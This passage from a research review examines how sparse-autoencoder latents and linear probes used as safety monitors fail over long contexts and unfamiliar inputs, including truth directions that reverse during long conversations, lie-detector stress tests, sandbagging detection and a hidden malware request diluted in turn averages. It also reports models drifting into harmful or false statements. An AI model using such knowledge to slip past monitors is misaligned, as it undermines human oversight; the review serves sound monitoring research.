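The test most relevant to meaning placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a three-by-three grid. The input was a random walk of 500 tokens across the grid, so only the text determined which words were neighbours. After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the grid and its activations formed the same layout. The predictable part reproduced this layout clearly, but SAE latents did so only partially. So a word can acquire a new role within a single text, and a latent for "apple" can keep detecting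 "apple" without reflecting that role. The latent's meaning hasn't changed, but it captures less of what the model now represents about the word.

None of these texts was longer than about 500 tokens. The method also worked less well about 80% of the way through Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may be right for late layers.

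### How long a latent's signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, followed individual latents instead of whole activations. Let pⱼ(t) be the component of the activation at token t along latent j's decoder direction. They define the latent's persistence after τ more tokens as

Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ(t + τ) | j fires at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ(t) | j fires at t] − E[pⱼ])

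where E is an average over tokens. Suppose the component along the bank's refund direction averages 1 overall, 5 when the refund latent fires, and 2 a hundred tokens after it has fired. Then R(100) is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that the whole increase was still there, and 0 that the signal had returned to its usual level.

The control texts consisted of sentences from different documents, so each sentence made sense but the text as a whole did not. Persistence fell roughly as a power law in both kinds of text, with an exponent of 0.32 for real documents and about 0.9 for the control. These exponents imply that the signal after 100 tokens is about 23% of its value after one token in a real document, and less than 2% in the control.

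The measure doesn't distinguish a signal that persists in the model from one that reappears because the text returns to the subject. In both cases, the direction's value at a given token depends partly on earlier text. An alarm that uses this value directly, as a linear probe does, can't always distinguish a request made now from one made a few sentences ago. This mild change of meaning affects probes more than latents, whose threshold may filter out the weaker signal.

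The measurements covered only latents that fired at least 256 times, in documents of up to 1,024 tokens, so they provide little evidence about latents for rare requests or about long chats.

Luo and colleagues added latents' earlier coefficients to the reconstruction, which improved it only slightly. Coefficients from the previous token reduced the reconstruction error by 0.6% to 0.9% on Pythia 160M and by about 0.4% on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, the reduction shrank to 0.02% at a distance of 16 tokens. By this test, the SAE loss's assumption that tokens are independent adds little reconstruction error, because every activation already contains much of the context and an ordinary encoder can use it.

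### Persistent SAEs

The new design in the same paper gives each latent a memory. An ordinary encoder computes a coefficient a for the current token, and the latent's state h combines it with the previous state:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

The decoder reads h instead of a. Each latent learns its own λ, between 0 and 0.999. If the latent stops firing, its state halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens:

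| λ | Half-life in tokens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | Typical latent, Pythia 160M |
| 0.34 | 0.6 | Typical latent, Pythia 12B |
| 0.92 | 8 | A latent for cosmology, Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.99 | 69 | For comparison |
| 0.999 | 693 | Upper limit during training |

The design lets a latent keep its state for hundreds of tokens, but trained latents rarely do so. The cosmology latent decays the slowest of the examples Luo and colleagues list, and its state falls to 2% after about 50 tokens. Signals that last much longer, including those in the prompt-injection test covered in a later section, must come mainly from latents that fire again.

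A long memory would also make a latent slower to respond. With λ at 0.99, a single firing at strength 1 raises the state by only 0.01, and the latent would have to fire at that strength on 69 tokens in a row to reach 0.5, so a short request would not trigger an alarm whose threshold was set for an ordinary latent.

Persistent SAEs explained about as much variance as BatchTopK SAEs, with 93% compared with 94% on Pythia 160M and 73% for both on Gemma-2-2B. Part of the variance that persistent SAEs explain comes from the extra entries in their state, which has around 500 nonzero values per token. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest values, persistent SAEs explained 69% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

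The slower latents tend to track a text's subject. To test this, the researchers joined exam questions from different fields and trained a probe to predict the field at each token. The table shows the probe's AUROC on Gemma-2-2B. For the Persistent SAE, the 0.5% are its slowest latents, while the other two rows use random latents.

| Dictionary | 0.5% of latents | All latents | Variance explained |
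|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK, averaged over time with λ = 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Persistent SAE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 73% |

The Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few latents without using any labels. But the best probe used a running average of the older BatchTopK latents. Averaging ruins the reconstruction, which is a problem for feeding it back into the model but hardly matters if the latents are only used to raise an alarm. Someone who already has a dictionary could therefore try smoothing its latents before training a new one.

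### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* adds a term to the training loss that encourages some latents to stay stable from one token to the next. The method reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information. The added term is small when a token's high-level coefficients are more similar to those of the token before it than to those of tokens from other texts. The remaining 80% of latents are free to change from token to token.

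Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as BatchTopK SAEs, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B compared with 76%. Their high-level latents also changed more gradually. The largest jump between neighbouring tokens, scaled by the change in the activation, averaged 0.10, compared with 0.13 for BatchTopK. Luo and colleagues retrained the design and got the same 0.10 on Gemma, but the opposite of the original result on Pythia 160M. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.09 for the high-level latents and 0.17 for the rest, while the retrained version had 0.18 and 0.11. Reserving latents for slow information evidently doesn't guarantee that they will change slowly.

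Even when the training works, the resulting stability is not independent evidence about the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to follow reasoning across the tokens a model generates, on the assumption that high-level features stay fairly stable between nearby tokens. Because the dictionary is trained to satisfy that assumption, its features can't be used to test it. The smoothness of a Persistent SAE's slow latents isn't independent evidence either. Their states change gradually because the update takes an average, but the coefficients that go into the average jump more than those of an ordinary SAE.

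One experiment with a Temporal SAE comes close to showing features change their meaning. The researchers joined four unrelated passages (a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question) and plotted the eight most active latents. Most switched on or off at the boundaries between passages, but some kept firing in later passages unrelated to their subject, perhaps because the model still retained the earlier text.

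A monitor that relied on a latent like this would raise false alarms, and how many would depend on what came earlier in the chat. This is only one example, though, and the latent may still mean the same thing throughout if its real concept is "this text has discussed biology". To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could place the same harmless passage after different openings and count how often each latent fires.

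### Reconstruction on longer texts

The clearest measurement of fit comes from *Llama Scope* (2024). He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. These SAEs use a threshold, so more latents can activate when more are needed to reconstruct an activation. The error rose despite the extra latents, but it had levelled off by the end of the documents.

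For a dictionary that explains 75% of the variance, 12% more error would lower the figure to 72%. Some of the increase may also come from a change in the kind of text, since the long documents came from a benchmark and the training data came from a general web corpus. Comparing early and late tokens of the same documents would separate this effect from that of length.

The result shows a slightly poorer fit but doesn't establish whether any latent changed its meaning. An average over 32,000 or more latents could rise by 12% because they all fit a little worse, or because a few important ones stopped firing. The malware latent could be among those that fit a little worse or those that stopped firing. If it stopped firing, other latents might reconstruct the activation in its place, as with absorption, making the failure harder to detect.

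Current chat models accept contexts many times longer than 8,192 tokens, but researchers still train dictionaries on short texts. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses SAEs for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and one for Qwen2.5 7B trained on texts of 2,048. *S3-Attention* (2026) trains SAEs on Wikipedia text and uses their latents to find relevant passages in longer documents, which average 18,409 tokens in one of its tasks. It then scores the answers and summaries the model produces from those passages. A good score would suggest that enough latents remain useful at that length, but not that any particular latent keeps its meaning. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Llama Scope* test at 100,000 tokens or more, or measured the recall of a named latent at such lengths.

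### Averages over whole turns

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an SAE on activations averaged over each turn of a chat (one message from the user or the assistant) instead of on the activations of single tokens. Each turn then has about 128 active latents, regardless of its length. Averaging mostly cancels out details that differ from token to token, while preserving a topic or tone that runs through the message.

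On Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary SAE had a reconstruction error, as a fraction of the activations' squared size, of 0.16 on single tokens and 0.36 on turn averages. The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.10 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens, which is worse than reconstructing every activation as zero. Someone who wants to monitor whole messages therefore can't assume that the ordinary SAE's latents will work on averages as they do on single tokens.

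Averages over a turn can reveal properties that individual tokens don't. One answer in the test data wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged SAE activated latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand. They also looked at selected examples from documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. These examples don't show how often a latent misses its concept at that length.

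Averaging also weakens the signal from short passages. If a user hides a 30-token request for malware in a 30,000-token document, the request contributes only 0.1% of the average, and a latent for malware would probably not activate. Der and colleagues propose a nested design that trains both kinds of latent in one dictionary, with errors of 0.12 on averages and 0.17 on single tokens. The owner could then use the averages to judge what a long message is about and still check every token for a short request.

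## Conversations that reverse what a direction means

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning late in a text. They used questions with known answers to follow one direction, which separated true answers from false ones in Google DeepMind's chat model Gemma 3 27B, through whole conversations. By the end of some conversations, false answers about the topic under discussion lay on the side where true answers had been at the start.

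### Questions with known answers

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They filtered the results by hand and kept a balance between "yes" and "no", so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

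The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded Gemma's activation at that word. This gave them a true and a false answer to every question, regardless of how Gemma would have answered. They then fitted a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to distinguish true answers from false ones, and kept the rest for testing.

If φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers that look factual, the margin for a set of questions is

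margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Suppose the true answer about sound scores 3 and the false one −2. For the question about qualia, "no" counts as true and scores 1, while "yes" scores −1. The total margin is 5 + 2 = 7. After a conversation about consciousness, the sound scores are the same, but "no" scores −2 and "yes" scores 3. The total margin is now 5 − 5 = 0, which could also mean that the probe had stopped working altogether. Lampinen and colleagues therefore computed separate margins for generic and topic questions, which here would be 5 for sound and −5 for qualia.

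The margin stays the same when both answers' scores shift equally. If both scores for the question about sound fell by 4, to −1 and −6, the margin would still be 5, but an alarm that treats answers scoring below 0 as false would flag the true answer too. In the conversation about consciousness, all the answers' scores did move somewhat towards the non-factual side.

### Opposite day

The first version of the direction was fitted without any conversation. It was tested with a short prompt that told the model it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, with two examples. Within three turns, true and false answers to the held-out science questions had swapped places along the direction. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

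Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so in ordinary chats the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, and a probe can learn either property. To rule out a direction that tracked only expected behaviour, Lampinen and colleagues added "opposite day" versions of the generic questions, which tell the model to reverse its answers, to the training data. They still labelled the answers by whether they were factually true, so the refitted direction had to separate true from false with both kinds of prompt.

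### Two long conversations

Even the refitted direction reversed in two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both texts as though Gemma had written them. In both cases, the margin for topic questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in a live version of the consciousness conversation.

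Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer where the probe worked best on held-out generic questions, in a comparison that included the long conversations, so their results may overstate how well the probe works on those questions. But this choice can't explain the reversal on the topic questions, which appeared in nearly all layers where the probe worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the network.

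Gemma's own answers changed along with the direction. The table shows how many were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A lie detector is most useful when a model's words and its internal state disagree. Here they changed together, so a detector based on this direction would have missed the false answers about chakras. The model's identity counted as a generic topic, but accuracy on it fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god.

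### What triggers the reversal, and what undoes it

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction swung back and forth with the speaker. The researchers also undid much of the change in the chakra conversation by adding a single exchange at the end: a message telling the model it had been under evaluation and asking it to review its replies, followed by a self-critical answer. The topic margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The generic margin shrank, which they hadn't expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

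Openly fictional stories changed the direction far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more. Mentioning a false claim is evidently not enough to reverse the direction.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals, but weaker, and the 4-billion version changed little. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of its context. Qwen3 14B, from Alibaba, reversed on opposite day. But it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, about the same as guessing, so Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test it on the longer conversations.

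They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour. They fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer was "yes". Without a conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, steering the same way made it answer "yes" less often to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly its usual effect, so a result from one long conversation may not hold in another.

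### Truth, role or expected answer

These results could mean that the conversation changed what Gemma represents as true, that Gemma was playing a role, or that the direction never represented truth. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, in which the activations adapt to whichever character is speaking and the model's knowledge doesn't change. That would explain why the direction follows the speaker in an argument, why replayed text works about as well as live replies, and why stories have little effect. It would also make some of the reversals less strange, because "Do you experience qualia?" may have a different answer when "you" refers to a character. It wouldn't do the same for the reversals on questions about chakras, because those answers don't depend on who is speaking.

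*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides evidence against a change in knowledge. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Charles Darwin, then used a probe to score false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light waves. Prompts and biographical examples changed what the model said but hardly moved the claims' scores towards those of true statements. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved the scores only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones, and the fine-tuned model stood by the claims 14% of the time when challenged. The probe could register a larger change, since it measured a 28% shift for false claims about historical atrocities in a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

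Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the assistant's answers. This probably doesn't explain their different results, because placing the statements in the assistant's message made little difference. The model, the probe and the use of prompts instead of long conversations could still explain them.

The third reading has strong support from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested probes on 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the usual test, true answers come from the default assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the character's prompt. In a harder version, both answers follow the same character prompt. A further test sets truth against obedience by pairing a correct sum in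 the wrong kind of brackets with an incorrect sum in the right kind. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, where values below 0.5 mean that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones:

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
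| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| Simple statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves, partly on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day prompts. Lampinen and colleagues' direction had similar training but still reversed. Long conversations may have a stronger effect than the one-line character prompts that von Klinski and colleagues used, or the new probe may have learned a better direction. Testing the new probe on the chakra conversation would help to decide between these explanations. Role-play does affect the new probe, whose AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693.

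It is also hard to know when a probe has passed enough tests. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on three tests for misleading correlations, including one for obedience, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

A model can still have a stable direction for truth when the one a probe finds fails in some contexts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth, including scientific, logical and ethical truth. Each probe worked on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please the user and on statements that followed a prompt to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all these cases did well on every one. But steering along the general direction made the model slightly less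 confident in correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident. The direction that is easiest to monitor across contexts may therefore not be one the model uses to choose its answers.

The second and third readings are compatible. If the direction tracks what the current speaker would assert, it matches the truth as long as the speaker is an honest assistant, and reverses when the speaker is someone else. This explanation fits the evidence better than a change in the model's knowledge, at least for changes caused by a prompt or conversation. It would also mean that the direction kept its meaning and was mislabeled from the beginning.

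### Changes from layer to layer

Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish a mechanism for these reversals. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer, they fitted one direction that separated true from false statements under an instruction to be honest, and another under an instruction to lie. When the two directions first became clear, they were nearly parallel. They began to diverge around layer 9 and pointed almost opposite ways in later layers. The same reversal happened when the model agreed with a user's mistaken opinion and when it described left and right from another person's viewpoint. It also happened in role-plays that rewarded deception without asking for it, such as selling on commission.

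A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, seem to cause the reversal. When Yang and colleagues copied these heads' average activations from lying runs into honest ones, both the answers and the directions moved towards those of the lying runs. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie. Part of the reversal in late layers may also reflect the word the model is about to output, which is the opposite word when it lies.

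If models first retrieve a fact and later transform it, a probe in an early enough layer could still read the fact. This seems unlikely to work in Gemma's long conversations, because topic questions were already reversed in the first layers where the probe worked.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that ordinary reference text can also rotate a truth direction. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, they compared the direction separating each statement's true and false completions with and without a relevant passage. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, where truth is hard to read anyway, and most similar in the middle layers, though never identical. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

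### Directions for personas and beliefs

Measuring the role separately could test the role-play reading. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each. Subtracting the average over characters from the default assistant's activations gave a direction that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. Coding questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature moved them away. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along this direction reduced the problem.

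This drift changes the model's position along a direction, not what the direction means. Researchers could record that position during the chakra conversation and see whether, as the model moves away from the assistant end, the false answers cross to the side where true answers normally fall. If keeping the position in its normal range also prevented the reversal, the case for role-play as the explanation would be much stronger.

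Work on how models update their beliefs within a text suggests another explanation for the steering results. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 inferred the distribution that a series of samples came from. Its activations lay on curved surfaces and moved when the distribution changed. A fixed straight direction can point forwards along a curve at one place and backwards at another, which might be why steering reversed after the chakra conversation. Linear probes can still read beliefs from curved surfaces, though. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) also describes belief updates during stories as paths along curved surfaces, and simple linear probes decoded them well enough to predict the model's behaviour.

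### From labelled directions to SAE latents

Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Asking those questions may have influenced which role the model was playing. Later studies have mostly tested short prompts, and nobody seems to have repeated the long conversations on a model from another developer.

The experiments also don't show that SAE latents reverse. Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the assumption that latents keep one meaning throughout a text, but a probe adds up the contributions of many latents, so it could reverse even if each latent kept its meaning. Suppose a latent for sceptical explanations contributes +2 to the factuality score and one for mystical claims contributes −2. If the probe's training data contained no mystical speakers, the mystical latent's contribution could have any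 value, including +2. A conversation that activates that latent could then reverse the probe while both latents still detect what they did before.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes the closest experiment with latents. It strengthened or suppressed latents for deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, then asked the model whether it was conscious. The experiment examined how these latents affected the answer, but did not test whether they detect the same thing at the start and end of a conversation. Researchers could test this by running an SAE on the "Yes" and "No" tokens before and after the chakra conversation and identifying which latents account for the probe's change of sign.

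## Features tested on unfamiliar inputs

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that one neuron in the language model BERT seemed to detect questions about song titles in one dataset, sentences starting with a date in another, and people handling documents or devices in a third. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compressed part of a small language model to four dimensions. The compressed version made almost the same predictions as the full model on familiar patterns of brackets, but matched it much less closely on new patterns that the full model handled nearly perfectly.

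In both studies, the model stayed the same and only the inputs changed. The malware monitor could fail in the same way without a long conversation, for example if its owner chose the latent on English chats and many users now write in Korean. Researchers imitate this situation with transfer tests, in which they choose a latent or fit a probe on one dataset, freeze it, and score it on another.

A poor score can have at least three causes. The search may have missed a better latent in the dictionary, in which case the owner would search again. The latent may be the right one but cover only part of the concept, for instance because of absorption, and the owner would then add more latents. Or the model may represent the concept differently in the new inputs, so that no single direction works for both the old and new inputs. The owner would then use a separate monitor for each kind of input.

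### Answerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that detect whether a model can answer a question using its prompt or what it learned in training. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2. They searched using 2,000 prompts from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. In half of the prompts, the passage doesn't contain the answer. They recorded each latent's value at the last token, fitted a slope and an offset to predict answerability, and kept the most accurate latents. They also fitted linear probes to the model's activations on the same prompts.

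On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were correct about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. Both transferred unevenly to four other datasets. The probe and several latents did well on arithmetic problems, which are unanswerable when they use a variable with no given value. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, whose questions are much like SQuAD's. The latents did badly on BoolQ's yes/no questions. On questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name, the probe did badly, while a few latents did fairly well.

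Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to the latents or the probe, so the problems came from new kinds of question rather than new wording.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent for each one with more than 80% accuracy. Chance can't explain this, because on the 600 celebrity questions the best of 131,000 latents unrelated to the answer would reach only about 60%. But in an earlier layer, which they examined more closely, the latents that did well on BoolQ, arithmetic and celebrity questions were not the ones that the SQuAD search had picked. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

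They conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents exist. But a latent that works well on one dataset may not represent answerability. A latent for famous actors, for example, would separate the celebrity questions perfectly and be useless on arithmetic. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a dataset-level concept, meaning that the direction tracks the concept only in the region of activation space that one dataset occupies. So the dictionary had a usable latent for each dataset but may not have had one that works for all of them.

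Heindrich and colleagues refitted the probes on ten different samples of SQuAD. The refitted probes had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, so one successful transfer may be partly luck.

### Better directions in the same activations

In some cases the activations contained a direction that worked on unfamiliar inputs, but the fitting procedure didn't find it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets that the probes hadn't been fitted on. Restricting the activations to a small subset of their principal components brought the probes' accuracy close to that of probes trained on the test data. Probes fitted without this restriction had apparently put much of their weight on surface features of their training examples.

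Yoo and Skapars looked for such components by having a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and judge whether they suggested a general kind of deception. This method closed 78% of the gap to the best probe on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

Ying and colleagues found a similar result with truth probes. A probe trained on statements following a prompt to play a dishonest person scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. However, their probe trained on all kinds of truth together worked on both sets of statements.

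But the joint probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses one direction for both datasets. Suppose a concept lies along direction a in one dataset and along a perpendicular direction b in another. A probe along a + b can detect the concept in both datasets, even though they share no direction. A stricter test would leave one dataset out of training and score the joint probe on it.

Good transfer can also mislead when the datasets have too much in common. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies about one topic scored an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about another, in all six pairings. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probes may have learned to recognize the template rather than lying.

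An SAE can also lose information that transfers to unfamiliar inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tests probes on eight datasets that differ from the probes' training data. On both Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, probes on the model's activations outperformed probes on SAE latents. Adding masking to the SAE's training improved the results of the SAE probes. The model and test data were the same, so at least part of the original gap must have come from the SAE.

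### Partial coverage with few false alarms

A latent that rarely fires on the wrong inputs can still miss much of its concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an image model's representations of photos from ten classes, but left out all photos of tench, a kind of fish. They then used labelled photos to find the group of latents whose joint firing best identified tench.

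For a ReLU SAE, 94% of the photos this group picked out showed tench, but it picked out only 61% of all tench photos. Its F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.87 when the training data included tench. For a TopK SAE, the best group reached an F1 of 0.80 without tench in the training data, while a single latent reached 0.98 with it. A linear classifier on the original representations separated tench almost perfectly, at least on the photos used to fit it, so the image model evidently represented the concept and the dictionary covered part of it. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so a typical missing concept could be harder to detect.

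Zhang and colleagues also created artificial inputs that lay outside the real data but resembled it in length and in angle to the data's average. Only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions selected for the photo classes. Choosing latents to exclude such inputs more strictly raised the error on real photos from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately how well a dictionary excludes unfamiliar inputs, how accurate it remains on familiar ones, and how much of a new concept it covers.

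Even held-out examples can mislead if their proportions are unrealistic. A language model's description of a Gemma-2-2B latent for the letter B had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The latent also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, so it understated how many tokens could contradict the description.

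Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whole dictionaries instead of selected latents. They trained one ImageNet classifier on an image model's output and another on SAE latents, then tried both on pictures of the same objects in other styles. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the latents added or cost:

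| Image model | Ordinary photos | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

SAE features helped in only five of the twelve tests on shifted data, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they improve generalization. Each classifier can use thousands of features, so we also can't tell from the results which ones kept their meaning.

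### Frozen probes for binding errors

The most encouraging transfer results come from a narrow task. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gives models a list that assigns a different task to each of eight entities, such as "sing" to the pilot and "run" to the baker. After 64 random tokens, the prompt asks for one entity's task. Models often name the wrong task, but a linear probe can sometimes decode the right one from the same activation. On the models' wrong answers, probe accuracy averaged about 0.32, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. When the list stayed the same but the prompt asked about a different entity, the probe gave that entity's task about half the time, so it picks up more than which words are in the prompt.

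Comparing the probe's prediction with the model's answer can help detect the model's errors. The score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the two disagree. If the probe is 90% confident in "run" and the model answers "sing", the score is −0.9, which suggests an error. Across 16 models, this score detected errors with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement. Predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did nearly as well as the score and doesn't require a probe.

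For six models, they then froze the probe and changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompts | Average AUROC gain over the model's confidence | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New entities and tasks | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| Different amount of interference | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New entities, tasks and text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| Different interference and new text | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

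These gains are measured against the model's confidence, so they could stay the same even if both detectors got worse. The result for new tasks is also hard to interpret, because the probe chooses from a fixed list of tasks and Ravulapalli and colleagues don't explain how it handles tasks outside it.

None of these changes altered the relation between entity and task. In another test, a later instruction replaced an entity's task, and probe accuracy on Pythia 1.4B's errors fell close to chance. Similarly, the answerability latents kept working with new wording but often failed on a new kind of question. A monitor that still works on reworded requests may therefore fail on a different kind of request. A later section covers trials of probes in deployed products, which include less controlled changes.

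### Telling the failures apart

Two further tests can show why a feature failed to transfer, which a single transfer score can't. The first repeats the search for a latent using labelled examples from all the datasets. The second fits a linear probe on several datasets and tests it on a held-out dataset.

| Cause of the failure | New search on all datasets | Probe on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
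| The search picked the wrong latent | One latent works on all of them | Works |
| The latent covers part of the concept | Only several latents together cover it | Works |
| The model represents the concept differently | Each dataset needs its own latents | Fails |

The probe test needs varied datasets, because a probe fitted on similar ones may learn a surface feature they share. If the probe fails on the left-out dataset, fitting a new probe on that dataset can show whether the concept is linearly readable there at all.

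The tench experiment suggests partial coverage, because the image model's representations contained the concept but the latents found only some of its cases. The deception probes seem to have used the wrong directions. Heindrich and colleagues didn't report a probe fitted on several datasets and tested on another, so we can't tell from their results whether the SQuAD search selected a poor feature or Gemma represents several kinds of answerability. For the malware monitor, a few hundred labelled requests in several languages would be enough for a first attempt at both tests.

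### The energy score

Model owners rarely have labels for unexpected inputs. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) propose a score that doesn't need them. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typos, fitted ReLU SAEs to its activations, and then added typos to test stories. The number of different latents active over a story rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained a typo than when none did.

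Their energy score combines this effect with the reconstruction error:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

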